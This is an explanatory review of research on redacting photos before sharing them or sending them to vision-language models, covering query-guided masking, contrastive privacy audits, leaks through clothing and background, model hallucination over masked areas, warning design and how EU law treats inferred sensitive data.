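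The tool is likely to miss some risks. In a separate test on labelled photos, it found only 53% of the objects that annotators considered sensitive, though it uses GPT-4o, an old model, and a newer one would probably do better.

Imago Obscura tries to handle combinations. It prompts GPT-4o to assess each object individually and then "analyze the relationships between objects in the image" to find what someone could infer. A single risk can list several objects, so the tool could in principle warn that a face and a medicine packet together suggest a health condition. But the labelled test scored objects one at a time, so we don't know how often the instruction produces a useful warning, or whether GPT-4o would have given the same warnings without it.

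### Sending only what a question needs

Someone who asks an online VLM about a photo usually sends the whole photo, though the answer may depend on a small part of it. *Query-Guided Visual Minimization for Selective Disclosure to Cloud VLMs* (Zaree, Katevas and colleagues, November 2026) presents QGVM, a program that runs on the user's side and blacks out the rest before the photo is sent.

Suppose the woman in the café asks what the tablets on the table are for. QGVM would process the photo roughly as follows:

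1. A detector finds the area that the question refers to, here the packet.
2. Other detectors independently list everything that might be sensitive, including her face, the text on the packet and the name on the wall.
3. A small language model reads the question, without seeing the photo, and estimates whether the answer requires each of eight types of information, such as faces, text or medical details.
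4. If a type is necessary, the program keeps only the items of that type that lie at least half inside the area from step 1. This keeps the text on the packet but not the text on the wall.
5. If the model is unsure whether the answer requires text, it checks each piece of text against the question and keeps only those that seem necessary.
6. The program blacks out everything else, including the background, and sends the result with a note saying that the black areas are deliberate.

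The estimate in step 3 comes from the model's scores for answering "yes" and "no":

p = e^yes / (e^yes + e^no)

The program treats most types of information as necessary if p is above 0.2. The threshold for text is only 0.03, because hiding a word that the question asks about makes the question impossible to answer, and because step 5 can still remove irrelevant text.

If the woman instead asked what colour her coat is, QGVM should keep the coat and hide the packet. It should also hide her face, even though the question is about her. Zaree and colleagues' main point is that a detail can be in the relevant part of a photo without being needed to answer the question.

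They tested QGVM on 256 questions about photos from DoxBench and 186 about images from a new set called Scene-Privacy, with OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol answering. They also asked GPT-6.1 Sol to work out where the DoxBench photos were taken, and used other programs to match faces and read private text in Scene-Privacy. The table compares QGVM with a filter that hides everything sensitive, a program that crops to the relevant area, and PGP, an image-compression method that keeps the content relevant to a prompt. All figures are percentages.

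| Method | Correct answers, DoxBench | Located within 1 km | Correct answers, Scene-Privacy | Faces matched | Private text read |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 82.6 | 25.7 | 86.7 | 98.9 | 80.2 |
| Hide everything sensitive | 41.7 | 6.7 | 30.4 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Crop to relevant area | 83.5 | 9.8 | 86.1 | 57.4 | 45.8 |
| PGP | 77.5 | 10.5 | 86.3 | 27.7 | 29.0 |
| QGVM | 85.3 | 5.8 | 86.5 | 4.5 | 23.3 |

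Hiding everything sensitive protects faces perfectly but makes more than half of the previously correct answers wrong. QGVM protects faces almost as well and loses almost no accuracy. Its small accuracy gain over unprotected photos on DoxBench may be due to chance.

A test with paired questions shows more directly whether QGVM adapts to the question. In each pair, one question required a private detail and the other didn't. QGVM kept the detail for the first and hid it for the second in 69.6% of 99 pairs, compared with 51.3% for PGP and 29.1% for cropping. A filter that ignores the question scored zero because it treats both questions alike.

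QGVM did less well in other tests. Claude Opus 5.5 located 34.2% of the photos QGVM had processed to within 25 km. That compares with 58.3% of unprotected photos, but it is not significantly different from the rates for PGP and cropping. On another dataset, of private items photographed by people with visual impairments, QGVM was too strict. When the question required reading private text, only 56.8% of the answers kept the key information from the answer to the original photo. A fixed filter would always fail a blind person asking about a pill bottle, but with QGVM they would still often get a poor answer.

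Most of these failures came from step 3 or 5, where the language model misjudged what the question required. The same kind of mistake caused 28 of the 30 leaks of unnecessary text that the researchers examined.

QGVM separates a face from a medicine packet by discarding whatever the question doesn't need. It doesn't estimate what the two reveal together, so it can work even for combinations that nobody has thought of. Removing the background helps in the same way, by hiding location cues that no detector would list as sensitive. When the background was left in, a geolocation program placed 15.5 percentage points more of a set of street photos within 750 km of where they were taken.

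QGVM treats anything a question requires as acceptable to send. If someone asks whether the name on a prescription matches the name on a passport, it would presumably send both, along with the link between them. It also keeps the background when a question is about the whole scene.

### Comparing edited versions of a photo

*Assessing Privacy Preservation and Utility in Online Vision-Language Models* (Chaudhari, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to defining compositional risk. It calls a risk explicit if a model can read the sensitive information directly from the image, and implicit if the model has to derive it from a combination of details.

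Their program starts with a list, however. It detects objects in preset categories such as location, education and occupation, and makes two edited versions of the photo for each object, one with the object blurred and one with a placeholder over it. A VLM then answers the user's question about each version, and the program calculates:

privacy gain = P(original answer) − P(edited answer)

utility impact = 1 − similarity of the two answers

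P is a score between 0 and 1 for how much personal information an answer contains. The user sees both figures for each version and picks which version to send.

This could detect some combinations without listing them in advance. If a model infers the woman's health condition only when both her face and the packet are visible, hiding either one should lower P. But it would miss cues that duplicate each other. If two signs name the street, hiding one changes nothing, so each sign appears harmless when the program tests it alone. The program can also hide all the detected objects at once, which would show that something among them matters but not which pair.

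If an online model answers the question for every edited version, as the paper's workflow suggests, its provider could reconstruct the original photo by combining a version that hides only the face with one that hides only the packet.

The experiment used 736 photos of 11 famous landmarks. A famous landmark is usually enough to locate a photo by itself, so the experiment didn't test combinations. LLaVA-1.5, which is much weaker than today's models, answered eight questions about each photo. After blurring, 90% of the answers fell in the lowest band for personal information, compared with 86% after masking. With either method, the answers stayed about 75% similar to the originals.

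Chaudhari and colleagues also used the same questions to measure privacy and usefulness. If a model is asked where a photo was taken and gives the same correct answer before and after the edit, the second answer counts as useful even though the edit failed to hide the location. For the question about marital status, editing made the privacy score worse on average, which the researchers attributed to the model making things up or misreading the image.

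### Masking, blurring, replacing or encrypting

The choice of hiding method affects who can recover the hidden part and what the photo is still good for.

| Method | Reversibility | Who can undo it | Usefulness of the photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid mask | None from the shared copy | Only someone with the original | Leaves an obvious gap, but the rest is unchanged |
| Blur or pixelation | Partial in some cases | Anyone with suitable software | Keeps rough shapes and colours |
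| Generated replacement | None, though pose or outline may survive | Only someone with the original | Looks natural but may mislead |
| Encryption | Complete with the key | Anyone the policy allows, or who controls the master key | Intact for key holders, scrambled for everyone else |

Monteiro and colleagues compiled ratings from earlier research of nine methods for hiding parts of an image. Masking, removal and generated replacement all rate highly at keeping people from recognising what was hidden, while blurring and pixelation rate low and are the easiest to attack. Yet editors in the researchers' first study often chose blurring or pixelation out of habit. An unfinished version of Google's Redact tool that Android Authority (2026) tried in August offered two strengths of pixelation and a blur, but no solid block.

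The pedestrian test seems to contradict these ratings. The matching program correctly matched only 9.4% of blurred people, compared with 16.9% of those replaced by Aufschläger and colleagues' system. However, the program had learned only from clear pictures, so the test overstates how well blurring protects against someone who prepares for it. The same paper cites a study in which an attacker restored blurred photos of celebrities and identified 95.9% of them. Blurring also damaged the pictures much more than replacement did.

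A labeled mask can also reveal something. Chaudhari and colleagues' placeholders represent the category of the hidden object, so a box marked "medical" beside the woman's face would still suggest that she has a health condition. A plain black box avoids this but may confuse a VLM. When Zaree and colleagues left out the note explaining the black areas, the share of answers that kept the key information fell from 82.6% to 67.4% on one set of photos.

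People often care about how the result looks. One of the editors blurred a bystander in a picture for a research paper because readers would see that something was hidden. A participant in the later study wanted her edits to go unnoticed so that viewers wouldn't know she had a privacy concern. Generated replacement suits her better, but it can also put false information into a photo, as when another participant used it to swap the fast food on their plate for something healthier.

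Encryption is the only one of these methods that lets a single file show different things to different people. The woman's sister could see the packet while everyone else saw a scrambled patch. But once her sister has decrypted the photo, she can take a screenshot and send it to anyone.

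## Does a redacted photo still reveal what was hidden?

A redaction program can hide everything on its list and still leave enough visible to reveal what it was meant to hide. Suppose it blacks out the face of a woman in a café. A check for visible faces will find none, but her sister would still recognize her from her coat and the way she sits. Counting hidden faces measures how well the program followed its list, but not whether anyone can still identify her.

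### Clues outside the mask

Programs can match pictures of the same person even when the face is hidden. *MIRAGE* (2026), which deals with bystanders filmed by smart glasses, lists clothing, body shape, posture and silhouette among the cues they use. *Dissecting Human Body Representations in Deep Networks Trained for Person Identification* (2025) cites earlier work in which blurring faces barely reduced the accuracy of such matching, possibly because people wore the same clothes in the pictures compared. If so, clothing can link photos taken on the same afternoon but is much less useful for linking photos taken years apart.

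A program can replace the whole person instead, but the replacement has to keep the pose to show what the person was doing. Aufschläger and colleagues accept that acquaintances may recognise someone from pose and build. Hiding more of a person also makes a video harder to analyse. According to *ReGenHuman* (2026), programs that recognise actions or answer questions about a video do far worse once faces, skin and clothing are gone.

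The surroundings in a photo can also reveal where it was taken. After the filter that Zaree and colleagues tested had hidden every sensitive item it detected, Claude Opus 5.5 still placed 23.0% of the photos within 25 km of their true location.

The shape of a mask can also help identify the object it hides. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (2022) makes this point with the example of a mask shaped like sunglasses. Letter widths and positions can similarly give away redacted text. *Story Beyond the Eye* (2022) found that in a typical PDF made in Microsoft Word, they leak about 13 bits of information about a blacked-out surname, enough to cut a list of equally likely surnames by a factor of 2¹³, or about 8,000. A photographed document would probably leak less because the camera blurs and tilts the page, but a box drawn tightly around a name still shows roughly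 how long the name is.

### Testing for clues that nobody listed

Nobody can list every such clue in advance, and asking a VLM whether a photo is safe is also unreliable. Bissias and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro a redacted photo of John Kerry and Leonardo DiCaprio. The model answered yes when asked whether anything in the photo could identify DiCaprio, but no when asked whether he could be identified conclusively. It cited several of the same details in both answers, including a red bracelet. When asked who the two people were, it named Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson.

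Their alternative, contrastive privacy, compares redacted photos with photos known to contain the secret:

1. Choose the secret, such as the woman's identity, and a list of things to hide, such as faces.
2. Collect the photos to check, called the audited images, and some reference images that clearly show one of the listed things, here the woman's face. The same photos can serve as both, as they did in all the experiments.
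3. Redact both sets in the same way, and keep the original references.
4. Choose a model that measures semantic distance, or how much two pictures differ in meaning. The main one in the image experiments, EVA-CLIP, turns each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. The distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity of two embeddings, so pictures of similar things are close together.
5. Measure how far each redacted audited image is from each redacted reference, and from the original of that reference.

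A redacted photo should be closer to the redacted reference, since both lack a face. If it is closer to the original, something in it still resembles what the redaction removed. The size of this violation is

v(x, y) = max{0, D(R(x), R(y)) − D(R(x), y)}

where x is the audited image, y the reference, R the redaction and D the distance. Suppose the redacted café photo is 0.42 from the redacted version of another photo of the woman, and 0.35 from the original version. The violation is 0.42 − 0.35 = 0.07. If the two distances were the other way round, it would be 0.

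With cosine similarity, the difference between the distances equals

e(R(x)) · (e(y) − e(R(y)))

where e is the embedding. The part in brackets represents what redaction took out of the reference, and the product measures how much of that is still in the audited photo.

The score for a collection is the largest violation over all pairs, so a single bad pair can determine it. With 30 photos in both roles, there are 900 pairs. The test also returns the pair with the largest violation so a person can look for the reason.

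An auditor may tolerate small violations, but their size has no natural unit, so Bissias and colleagues calibrated it with familiar images. Tolerating violations up to about 0.25 means assuming an observer who would miss the connection in roughly 95% of comparisons between pictures of dogs and cats.

### Hiding an actor and a restaurant chain

The researchers tried 34 ways of redacting 30 photos of DiCaprio. They used SAM3, a segmentation program, and six image generators, which they told to black out parts of each photo. They gave each tool a list of things to hide, written by GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 or one of the researchers. They also asked the six generators directly, without a list, to hide the celebrities' identities.

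They then gave the programs the harder task of hiding the restaurant's identity in 49 photos of McDonald's. The table shows some of the best results for each task. Usefulness is the similarity between a photo's embeddings before and after redaction, where 1 means no change.

| Secret | Redaction program | Source of list | Largest violation | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Researcher | 0 | 0.61 |
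| Actor | SAM3 | Researcher | 0 | 0.58 |
| Actor | GPT Image 1.5 | Researcher | 0 | 0.53 |
| Actor | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | No list | 0.08 | 0.67 |
| Actor | FLUX 2 Dev | No list | 0.21 | 0.77 |
| Restaurant | GPT Image 1.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Restaurant | GPT Image 1.5 | Researcher | 0.17 | 0.71 |
| Restaurant | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | No list | 0.21 | 0.74 |
| Restaurant | FLUX 2 Dev | No list | 0.30 | 0.86 |

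Only three of the 34 configurations reached 0 for the actor, and none did for the restaurant. A brand is harder to hide because the food, packaging, uniforms and building can all reveal it. One program left a carton of French fries almost untouched, and another left most of a restaurant's exterior visible.

The trade-off between privacy and usefulness is clear at the extremes, but results also depend heavily on the choice of program and list. For the restaurant, GPT Image 1.5 left almost the same level of privacy violation with the researcher's list as with Claude's much longer one, but the researcher's list kept the photos far closer to the originals. Newer or larger models had no clear advantage.

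The usefulness measure is crude, though. It counts any change in meaning as a loss, so removing the golden arches lowers the score even though the removal was intended. It also doesn't show whether the photo is still usable for a particular purpose.

These figures are the best of three runs, except for SAM3, which gives the same output every time. Without a list, Gemini 3 Pro Image scored 0.18, 0.23 and 0.53 on the actor's photos, so someone who redacts a collection only once may not get the best result.

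### False passes and false alarms

The best result for the actor is weaker than it looks. In one of the photos that Gemini 3.1 Flash Image redacted, the words "Leonardo DiCaprio" are still legible behind the blacked-out faces. EVA-CLIP didn't detect them, so the photo passed the test even though it shows the actor's name. The researcher had also refined the list by repeatedly checking the score on the same 30 photos, which may have fitted the list to what EVA-CLIP detects.

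The test can also fail a photo for reasons unrelated to the secret. One pair had a violation of 0.10 because a program hid a woman's face in one picture and left it visible in another. She was probably an aide to the president of Mexico, and her face doesn't identify DiCaprio. But the list of what had to be hidden covered all faces, so the test counted hers too.

Heavy redaction causes false alarms too. If a program turns a reference almost entirely black, nearly any photo with something left in it will be closer to the original than to the black rectangle. This may partly explain why the researcher's list of only seven items, including faces, hair and logos, did so well against the models' long lists. With SAM3, usefulness under GPT-5.4's list was just 0.12, and the violation was still 0.09.

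The pair of photos behind a score is therefore often more informative than the score. In one pair, a map of the ocean was the only prominent thing left in the redacted photo. Bissias and colleagues think this photo matched one of DiCaprio because he and Kerry are both associated with the Our Ocean conference. A list of sensitive objects probably wouldn't include an ocean map.

The researchers found a similar case in text. They ran four commercial redaction tools on 1,841 emails that mentioned Ken Lay, the former head of Enron. Google's tool removed his full name from all of them, but the test picked out one that still described how its recipient had sold $101 million of Enron shares and encouraged staff to buy them.

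To find out how much the results depended on EVA-CLIP, they repeated the test on the actor's photos with two other distance models, SigLIP 2 and MetaCLIP 2. They compared 94 redacted collections, three from each of the 30 configurations that used a generator and one from each of the four that used SAM3. The models ranked the collections in broadly similar orders, with correlations of 0.72, 0.57 and 0.35 between pairs of models. But 4 collections got a perfect score with EVA-CLIP, 11 with SigLIP 2 and 2 with MetaCLIP 2, and none got a perfect score with all three.

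The disagreement is partly over small amounts, since MetaCLIP 2 found violations of only 0.01 to 0.05 in the four collections that EVA-CLIP passed. Still, an auditor who used only one model would have declared some collections clean that another model flagged. Bissias and colleagues recommend using several models for sensitive material, along with a program that reads text.

### A child the model had never seen

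DiCaprio is famous, so a distance model has probably learned a lot about him, but most people who want a photo redacted aren't. So the researchers generated 100 pictures of an invented child in various situations and used SAM3 to hide the head and skin.

The ordinary SigLIP 2 detected no violation in the redacted pictures. It was then trained further on the unredacted pictures and 100 pictures of a second invented child, each labelled only with which child it showed. The retrained model detected a violation of 0.148 in the same redacted pictures. After SAM3 hid the clothing as well, the violation fell to 0.

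The ordinary model was like a stranger, who learns nothing from a child's jacket, while the retrained one was more like a neighbour or classmate who has seen the jacket before. Even if an off-the-shelf model can't identify the person in a redacted photo, people who already know that person may still recognise them, and those are often the people a parent is worried about.

The experiment doesn't establish that the clothing was the only clue, because hiding clothes also hides much of the body's shape. The retrained model had also been trained on the same pictures it was tested on, so it may have learned cues that a real acquaintance wouldn't, such as a recurring background.

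### What a pass does not prove

Bissias and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions, a redacted photo that passes the test does not reveal the secret. Their main assumption is that the distance model links every detail that could reveal the secret to the things the redaction removes. Under this assumption, a redacted photo that still contained such a detail would be closer to some original reference than to the redacted version, so it would fail the test.

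The proof is sound, but real cases rarely meet its conditions. The main assumption failed for the legible name because EVA-CLIP didn't connect the written words to the missing face. An auditor can argue that a link is plausible but can't check it for the unforeseen clues that the test is supposed to catch.

Whether a redacted photo passes also depends on the references. Adding more can raise the largest violation but never lower it, so a small set can make redaction look better than it is. With the researcher's list, SAM3 scored 0 on a subset of nine restaurant photos and 0.31 on all 49. A good set for a private person would need to include the clothes, rooms and friends that others associate with them.

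Each test covers only one secret. A café photo that passes the test for the woman's identity may still reveal where she was or what medicine she takes. The test also assumes that observers have only the redacted photos, so a pass doesn't protect her if the café has already posted the original.

These limits make the test better at finding failures than at certifying success. Its advantage over a checklist is that it compares whole images, so several weak clues can together bring a photo closer to an original reference even if nobody listed them. But the score doesn't show whether the similarity comes from a combination of clues or one strong clue, so a person has to work that out from the pair of pictures.

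### When a model fills the gap

Redaction can also put false information into a model's description of a photo. *Do Not Leave a Gap* (Guesmi and Shafique, March 2026) masked one object in each photo and asked three VLMs to describe the result. The models never mentioned the hidden object, but they sometimes invented others. When chickens near a fence were blurred or masked, a model described dogs or cows.

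The paper reports that 45–63% of the objects in descriptions of masked photos were invented, meaning they weren't in the original description and a detector couldn't find them in the picture. It also reports the share of the original objects that survived in the new description. In 23 of 24 results, the two shares add up to exactly 1. Their definitions give no reason for this, so the "invented" share may really be the share of original objects that dropped out. The example with the chickens doesn't depend on these figures, but the true rate of invention is uncertain. The three VLMs, LLaVA-1.5, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP, are also very old.

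Newer models also often fail to notice that an expected part of an object is missing. In *MissingBench-Verified*, Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) edited such a part out of 118 photos, such as the engines of an aeroplane, and asked ten models whether it was visible. The models were right at least 93% of the time on the unedited photos, but accuracy on the edited ones ranged from 44.1% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 75.4% (Gemini 3.1 Pro). After a model's first answer, the researchers showed it a simulated detector result indicating that the part was missing, but accuracy still ranged only from 48% to 82%.

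The images had no black gaps where parts were missing, so this result applies more to generated replacements than to masks. The researchers also chose parts that the object almost always has, which makes errors more likely than in ordinary redaction.

When someone redacts a photo before asking a VLM about it, a missing answer is a nuisance, but an invented one can do harm. If a program hides the medicine packet and the woman asks what is on her table, the VLM can safely answer "I can't see" but not "a packet of mints". A note explaining the black areas, like the one Zaree and colleagues' program sends, makes correct answers more common, but the published figures don't show whether it prevents invented answers or only refusals.

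VLMs' tendency to invent details also makes leaks harder to measure. If a VLM correctly names something behind a mask, it may have used a clue left in the photo or guessed from what such photos usually contain. *Mirage Probes* (2026) cites work in which VLMs gave confident and often correct answers about images they had not been given. A fair test of redaction would therefore compare a VLM's answers with and without the redacted photo, and count as a leak only what the photo adds.

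## What makes a context-aware system hard to build?

A program can learn from labelled examples which combinations are risky, or it can follow hand-written rules. Both approaches get harder as the number of combinations grows.

### Too many combinations to label

VISPR-Redactions covers 24 kinds of private detail. The number of ways to choose k of them is

C(24, k) = 24! / (k! × (24 − k)!)

That gives 276 pairs, 2,024 triples and 10,626 groups of four. The café and office experiment covered only 30 pairs.

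Settings and audiences multiply the number of cases. Combining the 2,300 pairs and triples with the 365 kinds of place that a Places365 classifier scores gives 839,500 cases, and adding 20 kinds of recipient brings the total to nearly 17 million. Most of these cases will never come up, but nobody can predict which ones will.

Collecting more photos is of limited help because many combinations of details are rare. Suppose each kind of detail appears in 5% of photos, independently of the others. Among the 8,473 images in VISPR-Redactions, a given pair would appear together about 21 times and a given triple about once. Even 100,000 photos would contain only 12 or 13 examples of each triple. In real photos, some details tend to occur together, so a name and a signature would appear together more often than this estimate, and unusual combinations less often.

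Hu, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a large dataset called VPD-100K because they considered earlier ones too small, too coarsely labelled and too narrow. Its finer labels, for things such as people and personal information on screens, should help detectors find more objects, but somebody would still have to judge what those objects reveal together.

Designers can reduce the work by grouping objects according to whether they reveal a person's identity, a fact about a person, or a place. They could then replace a rule about faces near medicine with one about anything that identifies a person near anything related to health. The broader rule would also cover a name badge beside a prescription, even if no labeller had seen the two together. But it would treat hay fever tablets and HIV drugs alike, and somebody would still have to decide whether a tattoo identifies a person.

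Another way is to let a VLM look for combinations itself, as Imago Obscura does. This needs no list, but it's hard to find out which combinations the model will miss. Query-guided minimisation avoids the problem by hiding whatever isn't needed to answer a question, but it can't be used when there is no question, such as when someone posts a holiday photo.

### Whose judgement should the program predict?

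Even if a team could label every combination, the labellers would disagree. *DIPA2* was designed to study one possible reason, culture, and has annotators from Japan and the UK. It contains 5,897 annotations of the perceived risk from 3,347 objects. Each annotation records what kind of information might leak, how severe the leak would be on a seven-point scale, who the annotator would share the image with if it were their own, and how widely they would let others repost it.

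Each object received 1.8 annotations on average, although four people looked at each image. If people annotated an object only when they saw a risk, fewer than half of them saw one in a typical object.

Baranouskaya and Cavallaro averaged the scores of all four annotators to get one label per image. A program trained on those labels can't learn how the two countries differ, and its predictions may suit neither. Separate labels for each country would avoid this, but people within a country also disagree.

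Knowing a person's demographic group may not help a designer much in predicting what that person considers private. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Privacy Evaluation?* (2025), 677 people rated how private various texts were. Their overall agreement score was 0.39, where 1 would be perfect agreement. People of similar age agreed about as little, with scores between 0.36 and 0.41. North Americans agreed somewhat more (0.49) and Africans less (0.31), though some continents had few raters. People may judge photos differently from texts, but the workers who labelled the photos in PrivacyAlert didn't agree well either.

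A program probably has to learn about each user. The best version of the program that Niu and colleagues tested correctly predicted people's comfort in at least 12 of 16 scenarios for 87.5% of the 486 participants, but it got all 16 right for only 44 of them.

Personal information was not much use by itself. Predictions based on people's stated attitudes were right 67.3% of the time, and those based on their earlier choices 76.0%. Predictions based on a good description of the scenario, with no information about the person, did better (78.1%). The best version (84.5%) kept a rule about a person only if more than two of their choices consistently supported it, and added general rules from earlier research. Giving this version more kinds of information about each scenario lowered its accuracy to 77.8%, so more context can evidently make predictions worse.

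The program could predict a person's answer to one scenario from their answers to the other 15, but a new user hasn't given any. The privacy profiles that Orekondy and colleagues found might provide a starting point. Most of their participants ranked kinds of information in a similar order, but a minority were especially sensitive about particular subjects, such as politics, religion or sexual orientation. A few questions about those subjects might therefore reveal more about a new user than many questions about information that most people rank alike.

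A program can also prompt the user whenever its confidence is low, and learn from the answer. But if it does this too often, it saves the user no work.

### Should it protect comfort or prevent inference?

All these programs try to predict how someone feels about a photo. That is reasonable if privacy means control over what one shares, but people can't object to a disclosure they haven't noticed. Liu and colleagues describe a 2019 online challenge that showed how a stranger could work out a hotel room number and when the photo was taken from one ordinary-looking picture. The person who posted such a picture might well have rated it as comfortable to share.

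Orekondy and colleagues asked fifty people how comfortable they would be sharing groups of photos, then how much it would violate their privacy to reveal each kind of information in them. The answers matched well for credit cards and passports. But by their own standards, people underrated the risk in everyday scenes such as family photos and cars with visible number plates. They overrated it in some photos that showed a name or birthplace, perhaps because many of these were official documents.

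A program trained to predict comfort will learn these blind spots. It won't flag the number plate because the people who labelled its training photos didn't mind number plates. It would also fail to flag tattoos and landmarks, which barely affected comfort in the café experiment.

Averages can also mislead because being more comfortable with sharing doesn't make a person safer. Akcay and colleagues found that women in their sample were generally more comfortable with sharing than men, and suggest that designers consider demographic differences when setting defaults. A designer who followed the average would give women fewer warnings, yet one participant considered addresses especially personal for women because of stalkers, kidnappers and robbers.

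A program that tries to prevent inference will instead warn people about faces they want to show and places they are proud to have visited. It is also harder to train, because human labels are incomplete. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) points out that people can keep only about seven concepts in mind at once, so annotators probably miss some private details in a busy photo.

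Disagreements between people and models are hard to interpret because their meaning depends on the system's aim. In *Rethinking Visual Privacy*, models marked more attributes as present than people did, by over 10% at three of the four severity levels. These extra marks should count as errors if the system is meant to match people's judgements, but if it is meant to find what an observer could work out, some of them may be details that the people overlooked.

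Orekondy and colleagues' scoring method suggests a way to combine the two aims, because users answer questions about facts and the program looks for those facts in photos. A user may have no opinion about a row of shops in the background, but she can easily say whether she minds strangers knowing where she lives. The program would then warn her about the shops only if they reveal something she has said she minds. It would still have to infer the location correctly, and her answer might change depending on who receives the photo.

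### Why most warnings can be wrong

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 photos on someone's phone are risky. A detector finds 80% of the risky photos and wrongly flags 10% of the others. It gives:

- 50 × 0.80 = 40 correct warnings
- 950 × 0.10 = 95 false warnings

Only 40 of the 135 warnings, or 30%, are correct. In general,

share of warnings that are correct = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

where p is the share of photos that are risky, r is the detector's recall and f is its false-alarm rate. A perfect recall of 100% would raise the share only to 34%. To make half the warnings correct at the original recall, the designer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to 4.2%.

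Test results can hide this problem, because private photos usually make up a much larger share of researchers' datasets than of the photos on people's phones. In Xompero and Cavallaro's results on PrivacyAlert, where a quarter of the photos are private, 63% of the warnings from the small scene-based model S2P were correct. The results imply that it also flagged about 12% of the public photos. If 5% of photos were private, S2P would give about 32 correct and 117 false warnings per 1,000 photos at the same error rates, so only 21% of its warnings would be correct.

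Checking for combinations makes false alarms more likely. A photo of a desk with ten detected objects has 45 pairs and 120 triples. If a program checks each one separately, with a 1% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.99¹⁶⁵ = 81%

This assumes the errors are independent, which they wouldn't be. If the program mistakes a mint tin for medicine, the mistake affects every combination that includes the tin. Still, a rule that seems accurate for one combination may make far too many errors when a program applies it to hundreds.

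A low share of correct warnings doesn't always make a detector useless. If missing a risky photo costs H and a needless warning costs c, it is worth warning whenever

P(risky) > c / (c + H)

If a miss is 20 times as bad as a needless warning, a warning is worth showing when its chance of being right is above 1/21, or about 5%. A detector whose warnings are right 30% of the time easily passes. But the 20-to-1 ratio isn't fixed, because people who see many false warnings may stop reading warnings altogether, including the correct ones.

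A designer can interrupt the user only for a few severe cases, such as a readable passport, and put a small marker on less certain cases that the user can choose to open. The threshold for an interruption can then be much higher than the threshold for a marker.

In the example, the detector also misses 10 risky photos among the 865 it doesn't flag. The lack of a warning therefore lowers the chance that a photo is risky from 5% to 1.2%, but doesn't rule it out. A program that gives no warning could thus make people overconfident, as Imago Obscura did with some of its users.

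### What should a warning tell people?

A specific warning would help the woman in the café more than "This photo may be private." It would point out that her face and a medicine packet are both visible, that someone might conclude she takes the medicine, and that hiding the packet would prevent this. If the packet belongs to her friend, she can see at once where the program went wrong and dismiss the false alarm in a few seconds.

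Akcay and colleagues recommend highlighting sensitive objects and letting the user choose whether to hide each one. Their survey suggests that reminders could help, since 90% of participants were concerned about their privacy online but only 74% agreed that they check photos for personal information before posting. They didn't test whether such warnings change behaviour.

In *Attitudes and Concerns Related to a Privacy-Enhancing Tool for Social Media Photos* (2022), participants considered a hypothetical tool that either protected photos or had another purpose. They had a better opinion of the privacy tool and were more willing to use it, but more of them worried that it would make personal or negative inferences about them.

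*Comparing the Effect of Privacy and Non-Privacy Social Media Photo* suggests that marking a photo as needing protection also signals that it is valuable, and users may wonder what the tool's makers could gain from it. If so, the most informative warnings may also be the most unsettling. "You may have epilepsy" is a worse message than "a medicine name is readable", especially if someone else can see the screen. A careful designer would describe what a viewer could conclude without presenting it as a fact about the user.

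Both studies measured attitudes. Someone who says she would use a hypothetical tool may still turn it off after its tenth false alarm.

### The checker becomes a privacy risk

A system that judges context needs the whole photo, whereas a program that hides faces can discard everything but the faces. The context-aware system may also need the recipient's name, the user's earlier choices and her answers to questions about religion or health. Together, this information could reveal more about her than the photo she wanted to check.

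The alternatives are to do this work on the phone or to send it to a company's servers.

| | On the phone | In the cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the photo | Nobody new | The provider, and anyone who breaks into its servers |
| Size of model | Limited by memory and battery | As large as the provider will pay for |
| Contacts and past choices | Can stay on the phone | Give the provider a profile of the user |
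| Correcting mistakes | Needs an update on each phone | Takes effect for everyone at once |
| Outside testing | Researchers can examine a fixed copy | The provider can change the model without notice |

The fine-tuned model in *Rethinking Visual Privacy* suggests that a model small enough to run on a phone can do at least part of the job. At 4 bits per parameter, its 8 billion parameters occupy 4 GB of memory. The 32-billion-parameter model that Niu and colleagues used for their predictions would need 16 GB at the same precision, too much for most phones. The researchers ran it on data-centre chips.

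One compromise is to analyse the photo on the phone and send only a description to a larger model. This keeps the woman's face off the server, but the description "woman with HIV medicine in a café", sent from her own account, still discloses the most sensitive information. Hiding unnecessary details before sending the photo helps less when a program is looking for unexpected combinations, because it can't easily tell which details are unnecessary when any of them might matter.

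Local analysis also carries risk. If the program saves its conclusions, anyone who unlocks the phone can search for every photo it has marked as medical. Deleting the conclusions after each check would be safer, but the program would then have to repeat its work and couldn't connect a new photo with earlier ones.

The program also analyses people who never chose to use it. The woman can agree to have her own face and medicine checked, but she can't agree for the man at the next table.

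### How European law treats inferred facts

A checker may produce the kind of information that European law protects most strongly. Article 9 of the GDPR covers data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. It also covers data about health, sex life and sexual orientation, genetic data, and biometric data used to identify someone. Organisations may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent.

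A photo of a face doesn't automatically fall under Article 9 of the GDPR. Recital 51, part of the regulation's explanatory text, treats photographs as biometric data only when an organisation processes them by technical means that can uniquely identify or authenticate a person. Face measurements that a server uses to recognise registered users would qualify, but a portrait on a café's website normally would not.

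A photo can still reveal something else on the list, such as a person's health. In 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that publishing data which can indirectly reveal sexual orientation counts as processing sensitive data. A Lithuanian law required some people to declare their private interests, and an authority published parts of the declarations online. The published parts could include the name of a spouse or partner. A name isn't sensitive in itself, but readers could infer a person's sexual orientation from it.

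The court applied similar reasoning to medicine in its 2024 *Lindenapotheke* ruling. It held that when customers order pharmacy-only medicines online, the details of their orders are health data, even if the medicines need no prescription and the customer might be buying for someone else.

That resembles the café photo, where the packet may belong to the woman or to her friend. The ruling doesn't settle whether every photo with a visible packet contains health data, because an order is tied to a named customer, unlike a packet on a table. But European law focuses on what data can reveal, and a packet reveals just as much when the person isn't concerned about it. That focus is closer to preventing inference than to protecting comfort.

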